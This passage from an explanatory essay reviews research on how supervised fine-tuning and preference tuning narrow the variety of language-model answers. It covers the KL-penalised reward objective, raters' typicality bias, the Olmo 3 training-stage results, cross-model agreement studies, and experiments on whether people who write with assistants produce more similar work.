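where p is an answer's current probability and a is its reward minus the current average reward. Suppose the model writes 1 half the time, 2 in 30 percent of cases and something malformed in the remaining 20 percent. The average reward is 0.8, so both valid numbers are 0.2 above average. The rate is then 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.04, and 1 pulls further ahead of 2 although the two earn the same reward. An answer that happens to lead gets larger updates, which increase its lead.

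Sinha and colleagues call collapse inevitable when training maximizes expected reward, but their equation leaves out the KL penalty, which pulls equally rewarded answers back toward their original proportions. That pull is weak when β is small, however, and a developer may stop training long before it has any visible effect. The drift toward one answer also slows as malformed answers disappear, because the rewards for both valid numbers are then closer to the average reward. Chance can also decide which number dominates, since a run that happens to generate several 2s early will reinforce them.

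### The raters' taste for familiar text

Raters may also reward some responses for being conventional. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias. They cite psychological research in which people came to like things they had met often, and judged text that was easy to process to be truer and better. To study the effect in preference data, they write the reward as

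r(y) = true quality + α · log π₀(y) + noise

The log-probability of a response under a base model is a proxy for how conventional the text is, and α measures how much raters favour conventional text when quality is equal.

The researchers estimated α with HelpSteer, a dataset in which raters scored each response separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness scores, and found that the more probable response tended to get the higher helpfulness score. The estimate of α was 0.57 using the base version of Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 using GLM 4.5, each with an uncertainty of about 0.07. Each one-standard-deviation increase in the difference in probability multiplied the more probable response's odds of getting the higher score by 1.42 with Llama and 1.47 with GLM. When the researchers used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted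 for correctness, the estimates of α fell to 0.46 with Llama and 0.49 with GLM.

Two responses matched on correctness can still differ in quality. A well-organized answer may be more probable than a rambling one and also deserve its higher score, so α probably includes some sensible preference for clear writing. In a second test, with five base models and four preference datasets, the models gave the preferred response a higher probability in about 52 to 62 percent of pairs, where chance would give 50. This test didn't control for quality, and in one dataset GPT-4 had supplied the judgments instead of people.

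If the bias is real, familiarity counts twice, through the reference model and again through the reward. Among responses of equal true quality, the best policy becomes proportional to

π₀(y)^(1 + α/β)

so a tie in quality no longer preserves the reference model's proportions. The exponent always exceeds 1 when α is positive, which makes frequent responses more frequent and rare ones rarer. More data wouldn't solve the problem. As *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* notes, even a perfectly estimated reward can contain this bias, because the raters themselves have it.

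The size of the effect is less clear than the formula suggests. With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, the exponent is 6.7, which would be very large. But the estimate of α uses the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response. For 200-token responses, the matching value of α is 0.57/200, or about 0.003, and the exponent is only 1.03.

Even a slight preference for conventional writing can have a large effect after training. Suppose a reference model writes conventional and unusual stories equally often, because each unusual story is less probable but there are more of them. If conventional stories get the 1.42-to-1 advantage that Llama's estimate implies for a difference of one standard deviation, they would win 59 percent of comparisons with equally good unusual stories. With β at 0.1, the trained policy would write about 33 conventional stories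 for every unusual one.

Zhang and colleagues also propose recovering variety without retraining by asking for several responses with their probabilities instead of a single response. In their illustration, asking for a joke about coffee five times produces the same pun about coffee getting mugged each time, while asking once for five jokes with their probabilities produces five different jokes. A collapsed model gives its most typical reply to either request, but the most typical reply to a request for five jokes is a list of different jokes.

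The researchers compared the methods on poems, stories and jokes, collecting 30 responses for each prompt. Their diversity score is 100 percent minus the average similarity in meaning between responses. Asking for several responses with their probabilities raised the score from 11.4 to 21.9 percent for poems, from 22.2 to 34.7 for stories and from 30.0 to 62.5 for jokes. Much of the gain seems to come from requesting several responses at once, since asking for five jokes without probabilities scored 58.8. In a separate test on questions with many valid answers, *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that the method did about as well as asking for all the answers, or slightly worse.

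The results are good evidence that a trained assistant can still produce responses it almost never gives to an ordinary request. They are weaker evidence that typicality bias caused the concentration, because the prompt should work whatever made the usual reply dominant. The prompt also helps only people who use it. It makes replies longer, so they cost more to generate, and it sometimes lowered the quality of the smaller models' writing. Most people who want a joke also ask for just one.

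### When does the argument hold?

The formula describes a fully trained policy, but real training may stop well before that point. Suppose an idealized training rule, without a penalty, multiplies every response's probability by e^(0.1 × reward) at each step and then rescales. After ten steps, the policy is exactly the best one for β = 1, and if 60 percent of raters prefer A, A still gets 60 percent. After a hundred steps, it is the best policy for β = 0.1, and A gets 98.3 percent. Stopping early therefore has much the same effect as a larger β. A language model also uses the same parameters for every prompt, so it may not reach the best policy for each one. Sinha and colleagues accept that early stopping and strong penalties are common remedies, but argue that these only delay collapse.

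The strength of the penalty varies in practice. GX-Chen and colleagues treat a β of 0.001 as common. At that value, a response with a reward just 0.1 higher becomes more than 10^43 times as likely as a rival that started out equally probable. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, finds that most papers include a KL penalty but some methods drop it. One method it covers periodically replaces the reference model with a recent copy of the policy, which weakens the penalty over time. If developers trained to the best policy at β = 0.1 and then repeated the process with that policy as the new reference, the result would be the same as training once at 0.05. A 60/40 preference would end up at 99.97 percent. The effect of β also depends on the scale of the rewards, since multiplying every reward by ten is equivalent to dividing β by ten.

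A larger β would preserve more variety but lower quality. Suppose a reference model gives a confusing explanation 80 percent of the time and a clear one 20 percent of the time, and 90 percent of raters prefer the clear one. At β = 0.1, practically everyone gets the clear explanation. At β = 1, 31 percent of users still get the confusing one. A β of 0.5 cuts that to about 5 percent, but it also reduces variety. On a matter of opinion where the reference model is evenly divided, a split that would be 60/40 at β = 1 becomes 69/31. In a simulation by GX-Chen and colleagues, a stronger penalty spread probability over more of the good responses but also left more of it on bad ones.

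The argument also depends on pooling everyone's choices into one reward. A 60/40 split between A and B can arise because 60 percent of people always want A and the rest always want B, or because everyone slightly prefers A but chooses inconsistently. Both cases produce the same reward gap and the same trained policy, but giving everyone A disappoints 40 percent of people in the first case and hardly anyone in the second. The problem shrinks when prompts reveal which group a user belongs to.

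Disagreement among raters may be error, in which case amplifying the majority is useful. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagree on 37 percent of comparisons in HH-RLHF, the preference dataset they used for their chat experiments, and that much of this is thought to be random noise. Suppose 80 percent of raters choose the correct answer to whether antibiotics cure influenza, and the rest choose the wrong one by mistake. An assistant that reproduced this split would mislead one user in five. If the reference model gives both answers equally often, an assistant trained with β at 0.1 would mislead about one in a million. But amplification harms users when most raters are wrong. If only 40 percent chose the correct answer, the same training would produce an assistant that gives it just 1.7 percent of the time.

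In mathematics tests by Slocum and colleagues, standard DPO did best on easy and medium problems, where concentrating on the most likely answer usually works. On the hardest problems, with up to 128 attempts, more varied policies found correct solutions more often, because repeating a failed method wastes an attempt. A person who asks a factual question usually gets one answer, so the answer most likely to be right serves her best. The objective applies the same β to her question as to the question about inequality, although concentration helps her and removes three defensible views from the answers about inequality.

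## Do trained assistants give less varied answers?

Most trained assistants give less varied answers than the base models they came from, and on simple questions they vary less than people do. Preference tuning causes part of this, but in the open models that researchers have followed through successive training stages, the earlier step of supervised fine-tuning often removes more variety.

Kirk and colleagues (2023) ran an early test in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, they found that reinforcement learning from human feedback made a model's summaries more alike, both for a single text and across texts, but made no meaningful difference when models followed general instructions. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, from the same year, Santurkar and colleagues found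 that the models' opinions clustered on those of one part of the population, as Parikh (2026) notes in *The One-Word Census*. To learn which training stage makes a model's answers less varied, researchers need a copy of the model saved after every stage, and the companies behind the most popular assistants don't publish those copies.

### One model family, stage by stage

The developers of Olmo 3, an open family of language models, did publish them, together with the training data. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), Karouzos, Tan and Aletras compared 13 of these copies, each with about 7 billion parameters. All descend from one base model, by three routes:

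- Think went through supervised fine-tuning on about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO on about 200,000 preference pairs followed, and then reinforcement learning with automatic checks.
- Instruct went through the same three kinds of training, but its 2.2 million supervised examples came from a wider range of sources, including several of OpenAI's GPT models. It had about 260,000 preference pairs.
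- RL-Zero skipped the first two stages and went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

The researchers drew 16 responses to each prompt in 15 tasks, ranging from school mathematics and news summaries to stories and contested questions of value. Their main measure was the average difference in meaning between two responses to the same prompt. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety, averaged over the tasks.

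| Route | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93 |

Supervised fine-tuning accounts for the whole net loss of variety on the Think route. On the Instruct route, it accounts for nearly three-fifths of the net loss, DPO for just over a third, and reinforcement learning for the rest.

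These shares depend on the order of the stages, because DPO can remove only the variety that earlier stages have left. When DPO began, Instruct had 62 percent of the base model's variety and lost 37 percent of that, while Think had 38 percent and lost about a tenth of it. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that once a model's responses are nearly all alike, the chosen and rejected responses are too similar for DPO to change the model much more. So Think's 4-point loss is a poor guide to how strongly DPO narrows models in general.

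Comparing Think and Instruct is also complicated because Instruct's supervised stage started from a copy of Think that had already been through supervised fine-tuning, rather than from the base model. That copy had 38 percent of the original variety, and training on the broader data raised this to 62 percent. Supervised fine-tuning can therefore add variety as well as remove it, and the breadth of the examples seems to matter a good deal. DPO and reinforcement learning then removed all of the recovered variety, and Instruct finished slightly below Think.

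RL-Zero kept nearly all its variety but improved much less. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, its versions solved 50 to 61 percent on the first try, compared with 93 percent for Think and 80 percent for Instruct. Another language model judged its stories to be about as good as the base model's.

The loss of variety was mainly in meaning. On the story task, Think's score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its score for varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Someone comparing only the words would have concluded that training made the stories more varied. By one measure, the number of truly dissimilar stories among 16 fell from 6.9 to about 2.6 for both Think and Instruct. The judging model still preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97 percent of the time, so comparisons of single stories showed a large gain in quality but not the loss of variety.

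Variety fell most steeply for Think on questions of value and on common misconceptions. On PRISM, a dataset used for contested topics, Think lost 78 percent of the base model's variety. Yet on a separate measure of logical contradiction, Think's 16 responses still tended to contradict one another, whereas Instruct's didn't. Karouzos and colleagues couldn't tell whether these contradictions reflected several real positions or just inconsistency, and their measures don't identify which views had disappeared.

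### Fewer answers, or fewer wrong ones?

Wrong answers can vary more than correct ones, so some of the decline in variety comes from models making fewer errors, which harms no one. Karouzos and colleagues estimated the size of this effect by repeating their measurement on six tasks with checkable answers and counting only the correct responses. On HumanEval, a programming test, less than 10 percent of the decline remained, so nearly all of it came from removing errors. The remaining share was 38 percent on another programming test, 57 to 64 percent on mathematics, and 83 percent on IFEval, where responses must follow instructions about their form. The same calculation can't be done for the question about income inequality, because it has no list of correct answers.

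Shypula and colleagues (2025) found that preference-tuned models keep more diversity among their high-quality outputs, according to the summary by Karouzos and colleagues. This is an important objection to treating every fall in variety as damage. But good answers can still become more alike, even when there are more distinct ones to choose from. Suppose a base model writes 16 stories, of which three are good, each with its own plot. A tuned model writes 15 good stories, divided equally among five plots. A reader who wants a good story now has five plots to choose from instead of three. But two good stories picked at random from the tuned model share a plot one time in seven, while the base model's good stories never do.

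Which of these facts matters depends on who is using the model. A novelist who requests 16 drafts benefits from the tuned model. If a thousand people each request one story, far more of them will get a good one from the tuned model, but more of the good stories will resemble each other.

Concentration does clear harm when the usual answer is wrong. Karouzos and colleagues tried taking the most common of a model's 16 answers on TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions. This normally improves accuracy, because errors are scattered across different answers, but on TruthfulQA it made every model less accurate.

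### Do different companies' models agree?

A public that used several assistants would still receive some variety if each company's assistant had its own favourite answer. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Artificial Hivemind*. From about 26,000 open-ended requests that people had made to a chatbot, they chose 100 and collected 50 responses to each from every one of more than 70 models, 25 of which they describe in detail. They scored similarity in meaning on a scale where 1 means identical. For responses from the same model, the average score was above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o both used the phrase "sleek, without compromising" when asked to describe a line of phone cases, and two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote identical mottos for a self-help page.

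The paper won a best-paper award at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) criticizes it in detail. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that a score of 0.8 means little without a suitable comparison. Jiang and colleagues had compared it with the score for responses to unrelated requests, which is about 0.1, but any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary, whoever wrote them. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore scored pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as one metaphor that compares time to a river and another that compares it to a thief. The median score was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 percent of the pairs scored above 0.8.

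In *Artificial Hivemind*, 61 percent of pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. That is two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas, so there is still an effect, but it is much smaller than the contrast between 0.1 and 0.8 suggests. The paper's current text describes the unrelated pairs as a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline.

Schaeffer and colleagues also re-examined the paper's best-known example, a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues had described two clusters of responses, one about rivers and one about weavers. In responses from 43 of their models, 90 percent used the river and only 3 percent used weaving. The responses are better described as one favourite with many rare alternatives than as two clusters, but they are no less concentrated. It is unknown whether people would give more varied answers.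 The river is among the oldest human metaphors for time, and neither team has a set of human answers for comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

Parikh's census allowed only one-word answers, so it could count exact matches and avoid the problem of scoring similarity. It put 96 requests to 105 models, eight times each. When asked to name a tree, the models answered "oak" 95 percent of the time. For 28 of the 96 requests, a single answer made up at least 80 percent of responses. When asked to pick any word, the models chose "serendipity" 46 percent of the time.

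For 20 of the categories, Parikh could compare the models with people, using a published study of the first examples American undergraduates thought of around 2004. On average, the most common answer made up 69 percent of the models' answers and 36 percent of the students'. Only 31 percent of the students named an oak first. Asked for fruits, 14 percent of the students named an orange first, while the models named it in 3 of 828 answers. The students were clearly more uniform in one category, countries, where 66 percent named the United States while the models named Japan, France, Canada and others.

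The comparison isn't exact, since the students listed as many examples as they could and each model gave one. But the models' answers were still less varied when Parikh counted each model once instead of eight times. In the 14 categories with complete human data, the effective number of answers was then 2.2 for models and 8.9 for people. Parikh also reports that Wenger and Kenett found models' responses to creativity tests far more similar to each other than people's were.

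Models that avoid the favourite tend to choose the same substitute. When a model named a condiment other than ketchup, 91 percent of the answers were "mustard". Parikh concludes that someone who consults three assistants draws three samples from almost the same distribution. The data support this for one-word answers. But a shared preference for oaks harms no one, and the data don't cover the opinions, reasoning or style of longer responses.

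### Can users still get the other answers?

A narrow default matters less if users can get something else by asking. Rewording a request helps them avoid the most common answer, but many then get another common one. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of the request for a metaphor across 12 topics and 15 models. One told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. With the most effective rewordings, the most common idea's share fell from 48 to about 35 percent of the responses that a labelling model could classify. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, an increase that could be due to chance. When Parikh asked 44 models for an unusual fruit, they named 12 different fruits instead of 4, but durian and rambutan made up 78 percent of the answers.

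For opinions, the more important question is whether an assistant can still argue a view that its training disfavoured. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested this in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* by deliberately training models to favour one side of a cultural value, such as individualism or collectivism. They used questions about everyday decisions with two reasonable options, each expressing one side of the value. For each of six values, they trained one copy of a model toward each side, using GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4.

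At intervals during training, the researchers gave the models new questions in three forms. In the first, they used a neutral prompt to find the model's default answer. In the second, they described one side as a principle and told the model to follow it. In the third, they asked only which of the two options expressed that principle.

With supervised fine-tuning, the models soon gave the trained side's answer to nearly every neutral question, including questions about work and family, which the researchers had kept out of the training data. The models had originally answered for either side when told to, but as training continued, they increasingly gave the trained side's answer regardless of the prompt. The same happened with DPO and with reinforcement learning on a reward model, and faster when the KL penalty was weaker. When the models had to answer in their own words, they kept the ability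 to argue the other side for longer, but it eventually declined too.

In most failures, the model could no longer identify which option matched the requested view, so it was not simply refusing. The loss was also reversible. The researchers briefly trained Llama copies that almost never recognized the opposing side, or took it when asked, on recognition questions. Both abilities rose above 90 percent on new questions, while their default side stayed mostly the same. The recognition prompts were worded similarly to the steering prompts, which may explain some of the recovery.

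Companies train assistants with many aims at once, so we can't infer from the experiment how much of this ability ChatGPT or Claude has lost. But it does undermine the assumption that users can always get missing views by asking for them. The tests with metaphors and jokes found hidden variety in assistants trained for general use, whereas Dierking and colleagues trained their models hard in one direction until much of the variety became inaccessible.

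Karouzos and colleagues also tried making the Think models answer without reasoning first. Accuracy dropped on hard tasks, but variety hardly changed, which rules out the reasoning step as the main cause of the collapse in these models. They also conclude that the collapse cannot be addressed when the model is in use. That is too strong a conclusion from one intervention, since rewording can increase variety.

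### Models that vary too much

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* provides the strongest evidence that narrowing is not inevitable. The paper measures variety by the probability that two independent answers match, then divides the model's probability by that of the people it should resemble. If people split evenly between two answers to a survey question, two people chosen at random agree half the time. If a model gives one of those answers 90 percent of the time, two of its answers match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, so the ratio is 0.82 / 0.5 = 1.64. A ratio of 1 means the model's answers vary as much as people's do, and a ratio below 1 means they vary more.

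The researchers asked four small assistants from the Gemma and Qwen families to answer three large opinion surveys as members of particular demographic groups. Three of the models had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, while the fourth started close to 1. After fine-tuning on about 3,000 real answers, all four were within 10 percent of the human level on every survey. Fine-tuning on very little data could make the ratio worse. On one survey, the fourth model's ratio rose to 2.2 before falling again.

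On a second task, writing computer programs, the two Qwen models began with more variety than human programmers, and the two Gemma models began with less. Fine-tuning on human programs moved all four toward the human level. Some of Qwen's extra variety may have come from mistakes, because the human programs had all passed a test, while the models' programs only had to be readable as code.

A theorem in the same paper explains why enough data should work. If C is the probability that two answers coincide, then

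|C(people) − C(model)| ≤ √KL(people ‖ model)

When a model predicts people's answers better, the divergence is smaller, so the variety of its answers can differ less from the variety of people's answers. With a divergence of 0.01, the two probabilities can differ by at most 0.1. The result holds for any similarity measure with values between 0 and 1, not only for exact matches.

This fits the Olmo results well. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate examples, so the model's answers become less varied when two other models wrote the examples and more varied when the examples come from many sources. The theorem is less reassuring about preference tuning, which optimizes for high reward rather than for matching anyone's distribution of answers.

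### What preference tuning is responsible for

Other open models also change most at the supervised stage. Parikh gave the one-word requests to saved copies of OLMo 3.1 32B and counted how often each copy gave the most popular answer among the 105 models. The share was 23 percent for the base model, 54 percent after supervised fine-tuning, 58 percent after DPO and 57 percent after reinforcement learning. A smaller Olmo model followed a similar pattern. In Tülu 3 8B, the share rose from 5 to 22 percent after supervised fine-tuning, then fell to 19 and 18 percent in the next two stages. Some of the increase after supervised fine-tuning comes from models learning to answer at all.

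Parikh reduced that problem by reading the probabilities that the models gave to about six popular answers in each category. The preference for the overall favourite was already present after pretraining, when the base models ranked it first in 56 to 68 percent of the categories, compared with 17 percent by chance. In OLMo 3.1 32B, supervised fine-tuning strengthened the preference. The favourite ranked first in the same percentage of categories, but its share of the popular answers' combined probability rose from 44 to 58 percent.

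Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026), in *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, found a similar sequence when they asked OLMo 2 and Tülu 3 for random numbers in 100 different phrasings. A base model might favour 7 with one phrasing and 1 with another. After supervised fine-tuning, the phrasing hardly mattered, and the models' choices closely resembled the base model's choices with one particular phrasing. Preference tuning and reinforcement learning then made the same favourites more probable in nearly all of the 15 tasks tested.

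Pretraining doesn't determine the outcome, though. If models chose words in proportion to how often people use them, the most common answer would make up about 12 percent of the answers in Parikh's census instead of 63 percent. DeepSeek's V3-0324 and V3.2 came from the same base model, but V3.2's answers were on average about a third as likely as V3-0324's to match those of other companies' models. DeepSeek had only continued training and changed the reinforcement learning, which was enough to turn a conventional model into one of the three most unusual in the census. Much of the difference came from how widely V3.2 sampled its answers, and the difference shrank when Parikh asked for the most probable answer.

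Shared sources probably explain part of the agreement between companies, but this explanation has the weakest evidence. Think was trained on examples from QwQ and DeepSeek models, and Instruct was trained partly on examples from OpenAI's models. If many developers use examples from the same few models, their assistants will inherit some of the same habits even if no one compares responses. Jiang and colleagues suggest shared data and synthetic text as possible causes, but say companies' secrecy about training prevents a firm conclusion.

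Preference tuning itself had its clearest effect in Instruct, where DPO removed more than a third of the remaining variety. Kirk and colleagues' summaries show a similar effect. But the effect was small in Think and in the one-word answers, and in Tülu 3 variety rose slightly. Part of Instruct's preference data also came from a GPT model's judgments, so its drop in variety can't be attributed only to human raters' preferences.

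For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues collected 31,250 human judgments, 25 for each example, and compared them with scores from reward models and other automatic judges. The scores tracked people's ratings less well when responses were of similar overall quality but appealed to different people. An assistant should keep giving a range of answers in those cases, but training can turn a small error in the reward into a large difference in how often users see each of two equally good answers.

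Supervised fine-tuning matters even more because it comes first and usually produces the reference model for the KL penalty used in preference tuning. If that model already recommends the minimum wage to 95 users in 100, a strong penalty will keep the tuned model close to that rate. Developers who want varied answers after preference tuning therefore need to include them in the supervised examples.

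## Do people who use assistants become more alike?

An assistant with a narrow range of answers makes people's work more alike only if they use those answers without changing them much. Experiments suggest that many do. People who write or brainstorm with an assistant usually produce work that is slightly more alike than it would have been without one. There is much less evidence that the people themselves have become more alike.

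People can become more alike in style, ideas or opinions, and these don't have to change together. Suppose three people write essays about income inequality. Their style includes the length of their sentences and the formality of their words. Their ideas are the points they make, such as that a higher minimum wage makes workers less likely to quit. Their opinions are the positions they hold, such as support for a higher minimum wage or opposition to it. An assistant that polishes all three essays could make their style more alike without affecting their ideas or opinions. An assistant that suggests arguments could give the same idea to two writers who disagree, and one might use it while the other rebuts it. People can also write arguments they don't believe, so similar essays don't prove similar opinions.

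### Settling for something near the average

People who use assistants can become more alike even when the assistant works well and they use it carefully. *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls* (Castro, Gao and Martin, 2023) presents a model in which every user knows how she would like a task done, such as how long an abstract should be or how far to the left or right a news article should lean. These preferences form a bell curve around an average. An assistant that knows nothing about a particular user produces the average version. She can explain what she wants, but she stops when explaining more would take more effort than the improvement is worth.

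In a simplified case, an assistant keeps each text at 80 percent of its original distance from the average. Five people who want texts with a formality of 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70 on a scale of 0 to 100 would get 34, 42, 50, 58 and 66. The average is still 50, but the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) falls from 200 to 128, which is 64 percent of its former value because 0.8² = 0.64. The person who wanted 70 may be happy to accept 66 if the assistant saves an hour. All five users could be satisfied and right to use the assistant, even though their texts have become more alike.

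In the full model, the assistant receives an imprecise description s of what the user wants and combines it with the average preference μ:

output = w · s + (1 − w) · μ

The weight w equals σ²/(σ² + noise), where σ² is the variance of preferences in the population and noise is the variance of the error in the user's description. A more precise description therefore gets more weight. The user minimizes the expected squared distance between the output and what she wanted, plus a penalty λ for each unit of information she supplies.

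If σ and λ are both 1 and everyone uses the assistant, people within 0.87 standard deviations of the average, about 61 percent of the population, explain nothing and accept the default. Someone one standard deviation from the average explains enough to get, on average, halfway from the default to what she wanted, and someone two standard deviations away gets 78 percent of the way. Across all users, the variance of the outputs is about half the variance of the preferences.

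Castro and colleagues point out that output changes most for users with moderately unusual preferences, who are at the edge of the group that accepts the default. The default differs noticeably from what they want, but not by enough to make explaining their preferences worthwhile. People with the most unusual preferences may do the task themselves, if they can, because getting what they want from the assistant would take more effort. As explaining takes more effort, variance in output therefore falls at first, then partly recovers as these people stop using the assistant. If explaining takes almost no effort, outputs become nearly as varied as preferences, so an assistant that remembers what its user likes should cause less convergence.

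In this model, a slight tilt in the default can also go unnoticed. Suppose the default formality in the earlier example is 51 instead of 50, and every text still moves a fifth of the way toward it. All five texts then become 0.2 points more formal. The two people who wanted more formal texts are slightly better off, and the other three are slightly worse off. The sum of their squared errors rises by half a percent, from 40 to 40.2. Castro and colleagues prove more generally that, near an unbiased default, a small tilt has almost no effect on users' average loss, although it changes what they produce. A developer who monitored only satisfaction would be unlikely to detect the tilt.

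These results depend on the assumption that users know what they want and that their preferences never change, but many people consult an assistant because they don't know what to write. The model also leaves out differences in quality, although a weak writer may gain a great deal from moving toward the average. It shows that satisfied users can produce less varied work, but experiments are needed to find out whether this happens in practice.

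### Essays written with a base model and a tuned model

If tuning narrows a model's answers, people who write with a tuned model should produce more similar writing than people who write with a base model. Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, tested this with 38 experienced writers hired through the freelancing site Upwork. The writers wrote argumentative essays of about 300 words on ten questions from a New York Times series for students, including one about the most important things students learn at school.

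In each session, a writer wrote one essay alone, one with the base model GPT-3 and one with InstructGPT, its tuned version. The order was random, and each essay was on a different topic. This gave the researchers 100 essays of each kind, ten on each topic.

When a writer pressed Tab, the model offered five ways to continue the text. Writers had to request suggestions at least five times per essay but could reject them all. They accepted a suggestion about 70 percent of the time with both GPT-3 and InstructGPT. GPT-3 wrote 36 percent of the characters in the essays it assisted, and InstructGPT wrote 32 percent. Greater similarity among the InstructGPT essays therefore can't be due to writers using more of its text.

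To compare ideas, the researchers had another language model summarize each essay in about seven key points. They then measured how much the wording of these points overlapped between essays on the same topic, from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical wording). They also grouped similarly worded points to count the distinct ones, and counted repeated phrases in the essays themselves.

| | Alone | With GPT-3 | With InstructGPT |
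|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap of key points between essays | 0.154 | 0.158 | 0.166 |
| Distinct key points | 94.1% | 92.7% | 87.7% |
| Distinct five-word phrases | 99.1% | 98.8% | 97.7% |

Only the essays written with InstructGPT were significantly more alike than those written alone. Their key points overlapped 8 percent more, and the share of key points that repeated another rose from about 6 to 12 percent. That share depends on how similar two points must be to count as the same, but the InstructGPT essays had the fewest distinct points at all four cut-offs that Padmakumar and He tried. The writers used "keep up with the news" six times in the essays they wrote alone and 14 times in those they wrote with InstructGPT.

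Because the software recorded every keystroke, the researchers could separate the writers' own words from the model's. The phrases that writers typed themselves were no more repetitive with an assistant than without one, and their own key points were about equally similar in the GPT-3 and InstructGPT essays. The additional repetition came from InstructGPT's text. Even the five continuations it offered at one point in an essay overlapped more than GPT-3's (0.20 compared with 0.11). In this experiment, people's essays became more alike because they accepted similar text from the model.

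The experiment is unusually good evidence that tuning matters, since the same people wrote all three kinds of essay. But InstructGPT had been through both supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning, and the experiment can't separate their effects. Requiring writers to request suggestions may also have led some to use more help than they would have chosen. One statistical test treated the essays' similarity scores as independent, although each score depends on the other essays, and this can make a result look more certain than it is. However, a different test on distinct key points also found a significant difference.

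Padmakumar and He measured wording and ideas. They didn't count how many essays took each side of a question or ask the writers what they believed, so their results don't show whether opinions converged.

### Better stories that resemble each other more

An assistant can also influence a text without writing any of it. *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) reports an experiment in which 293 people wrote eight-sentence stories for teenagers and young adults. The researchers randomly assigned them to write without help, with the option of one story idea from GPT-4, or with the option of up to five. Each idea was three sentences long, and participants had to write the stories themselves. Of those who could ask for ideas, 88 percent did.

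Another 600 people each rated several of the stories without knowing that some writers had been offered ideas from GPT-4. Stories by writers who could request one idea scored 5.4 percent higher for novelty and 3.7 percent higher for usefulness than stories by writers without help. Usefulness here meant suitability for the audience and potential as a published book. When writers could request up to five ideas, the gains were 8.1 and 9.0 percent. Readers also enjoyed these stories more and considered them better written.

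To measure similarity, Doshi and Hauser converted each story into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and compared it with the average of the other stories from the same group. On a scale of 0 to 100, similarity rose by 0.87 points with one idea and by 0.72 points with five. Scores in the group without help spanned 8.1 points, so the increases were about 11 and 9 percent of that range. This comparison is rough because a range depends entirely on the two most extreme stories.

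Offering writers more ideas did little to reduce the convergence. Those who could request up to five requested 2.55 on average, so many had several to choose from. But everyone's ideas came from the same model, and requesting more ideas doesn't widen the narrow range it produces.

The embeddings reflect both plot and wording, so the similarity scores mix ideas with style. Some of the convergence was probably in the ideas, since GPT-4 supplied only a starting point and the finished stories were about 5 percent more similar to its suggestions than unassisted stories were. Some may also have been a side effect of better writing. Before the experiment, participants took a creativity test in which they listed ten words as different from each other as possible. People with low scores gained up to 11 percent in novelty, while those with high scores gained almost nothing. If the weakest stories became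 more competent, that would have made the group's stories more alike, and few readers would object to that kind of similarity.

According to the description of the published data, Doshi and Hauser dropped writers who were supposed to work without AI but admitted using it. This kept AI out of the comparison group, but the remaining writers may have differed a little from a random sample, which is a reason for slight caution about the comparison.

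Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which each person gains from a choice that leaves the group worse off. Each writer gets a better story by asking an AI for an idea, but the stories as a whole are less varied. Most readers rated only six stories and could hardly have noticed this, so a reward model fitted to their ratings would have scored the assisted stories higher.

Brainstorming seems to involve the same trade-off. In a study by Gideon Nave, Christian Terwiesch and others, ChatGPT improved the quality of individual ideas but made the ideas within a group more alike, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the University of Pennsylvania's business school. That helps someone who needs one good slogan, but it may not help a company hoping for one breakthrough among a hundred proposals.

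### How large is the effect across studies?

*Does generative AI make us think alike?* (De Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) combined 61 results from 19 studies of people who did creative work with AI and found a small but statistically significant loss of variety in meaning. A conference version of the analysis, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), puts the effect at 0.334 standard deviations. If similarity scores with and without AI follow bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen score from assisted work would be higher than one from unassisted work about 59 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if AI made no difference.

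The standard deviation here measures how much similarity scores vary, not how widely people's ideas vary, so the result doesn't mean that a third of all variety disappears. The same effect size could be a large loss of variety in a study whose scores were widely scattered, or a slight one if the scores were nearly identical. The direction of the average effect is clearer than its size in any particular setting.

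De Rooij and Biskjaer accounted for the tendency of results from the same study to resemble each other. They also checked whether their conclusion depended on particular analytical choices or on publication bias, which arises when researchers publish positive findings more readily than null ones. They concluded that the effect was robust and that publication bias didn't explain it, though tests for such bias can easily miss it with only 19 studies.

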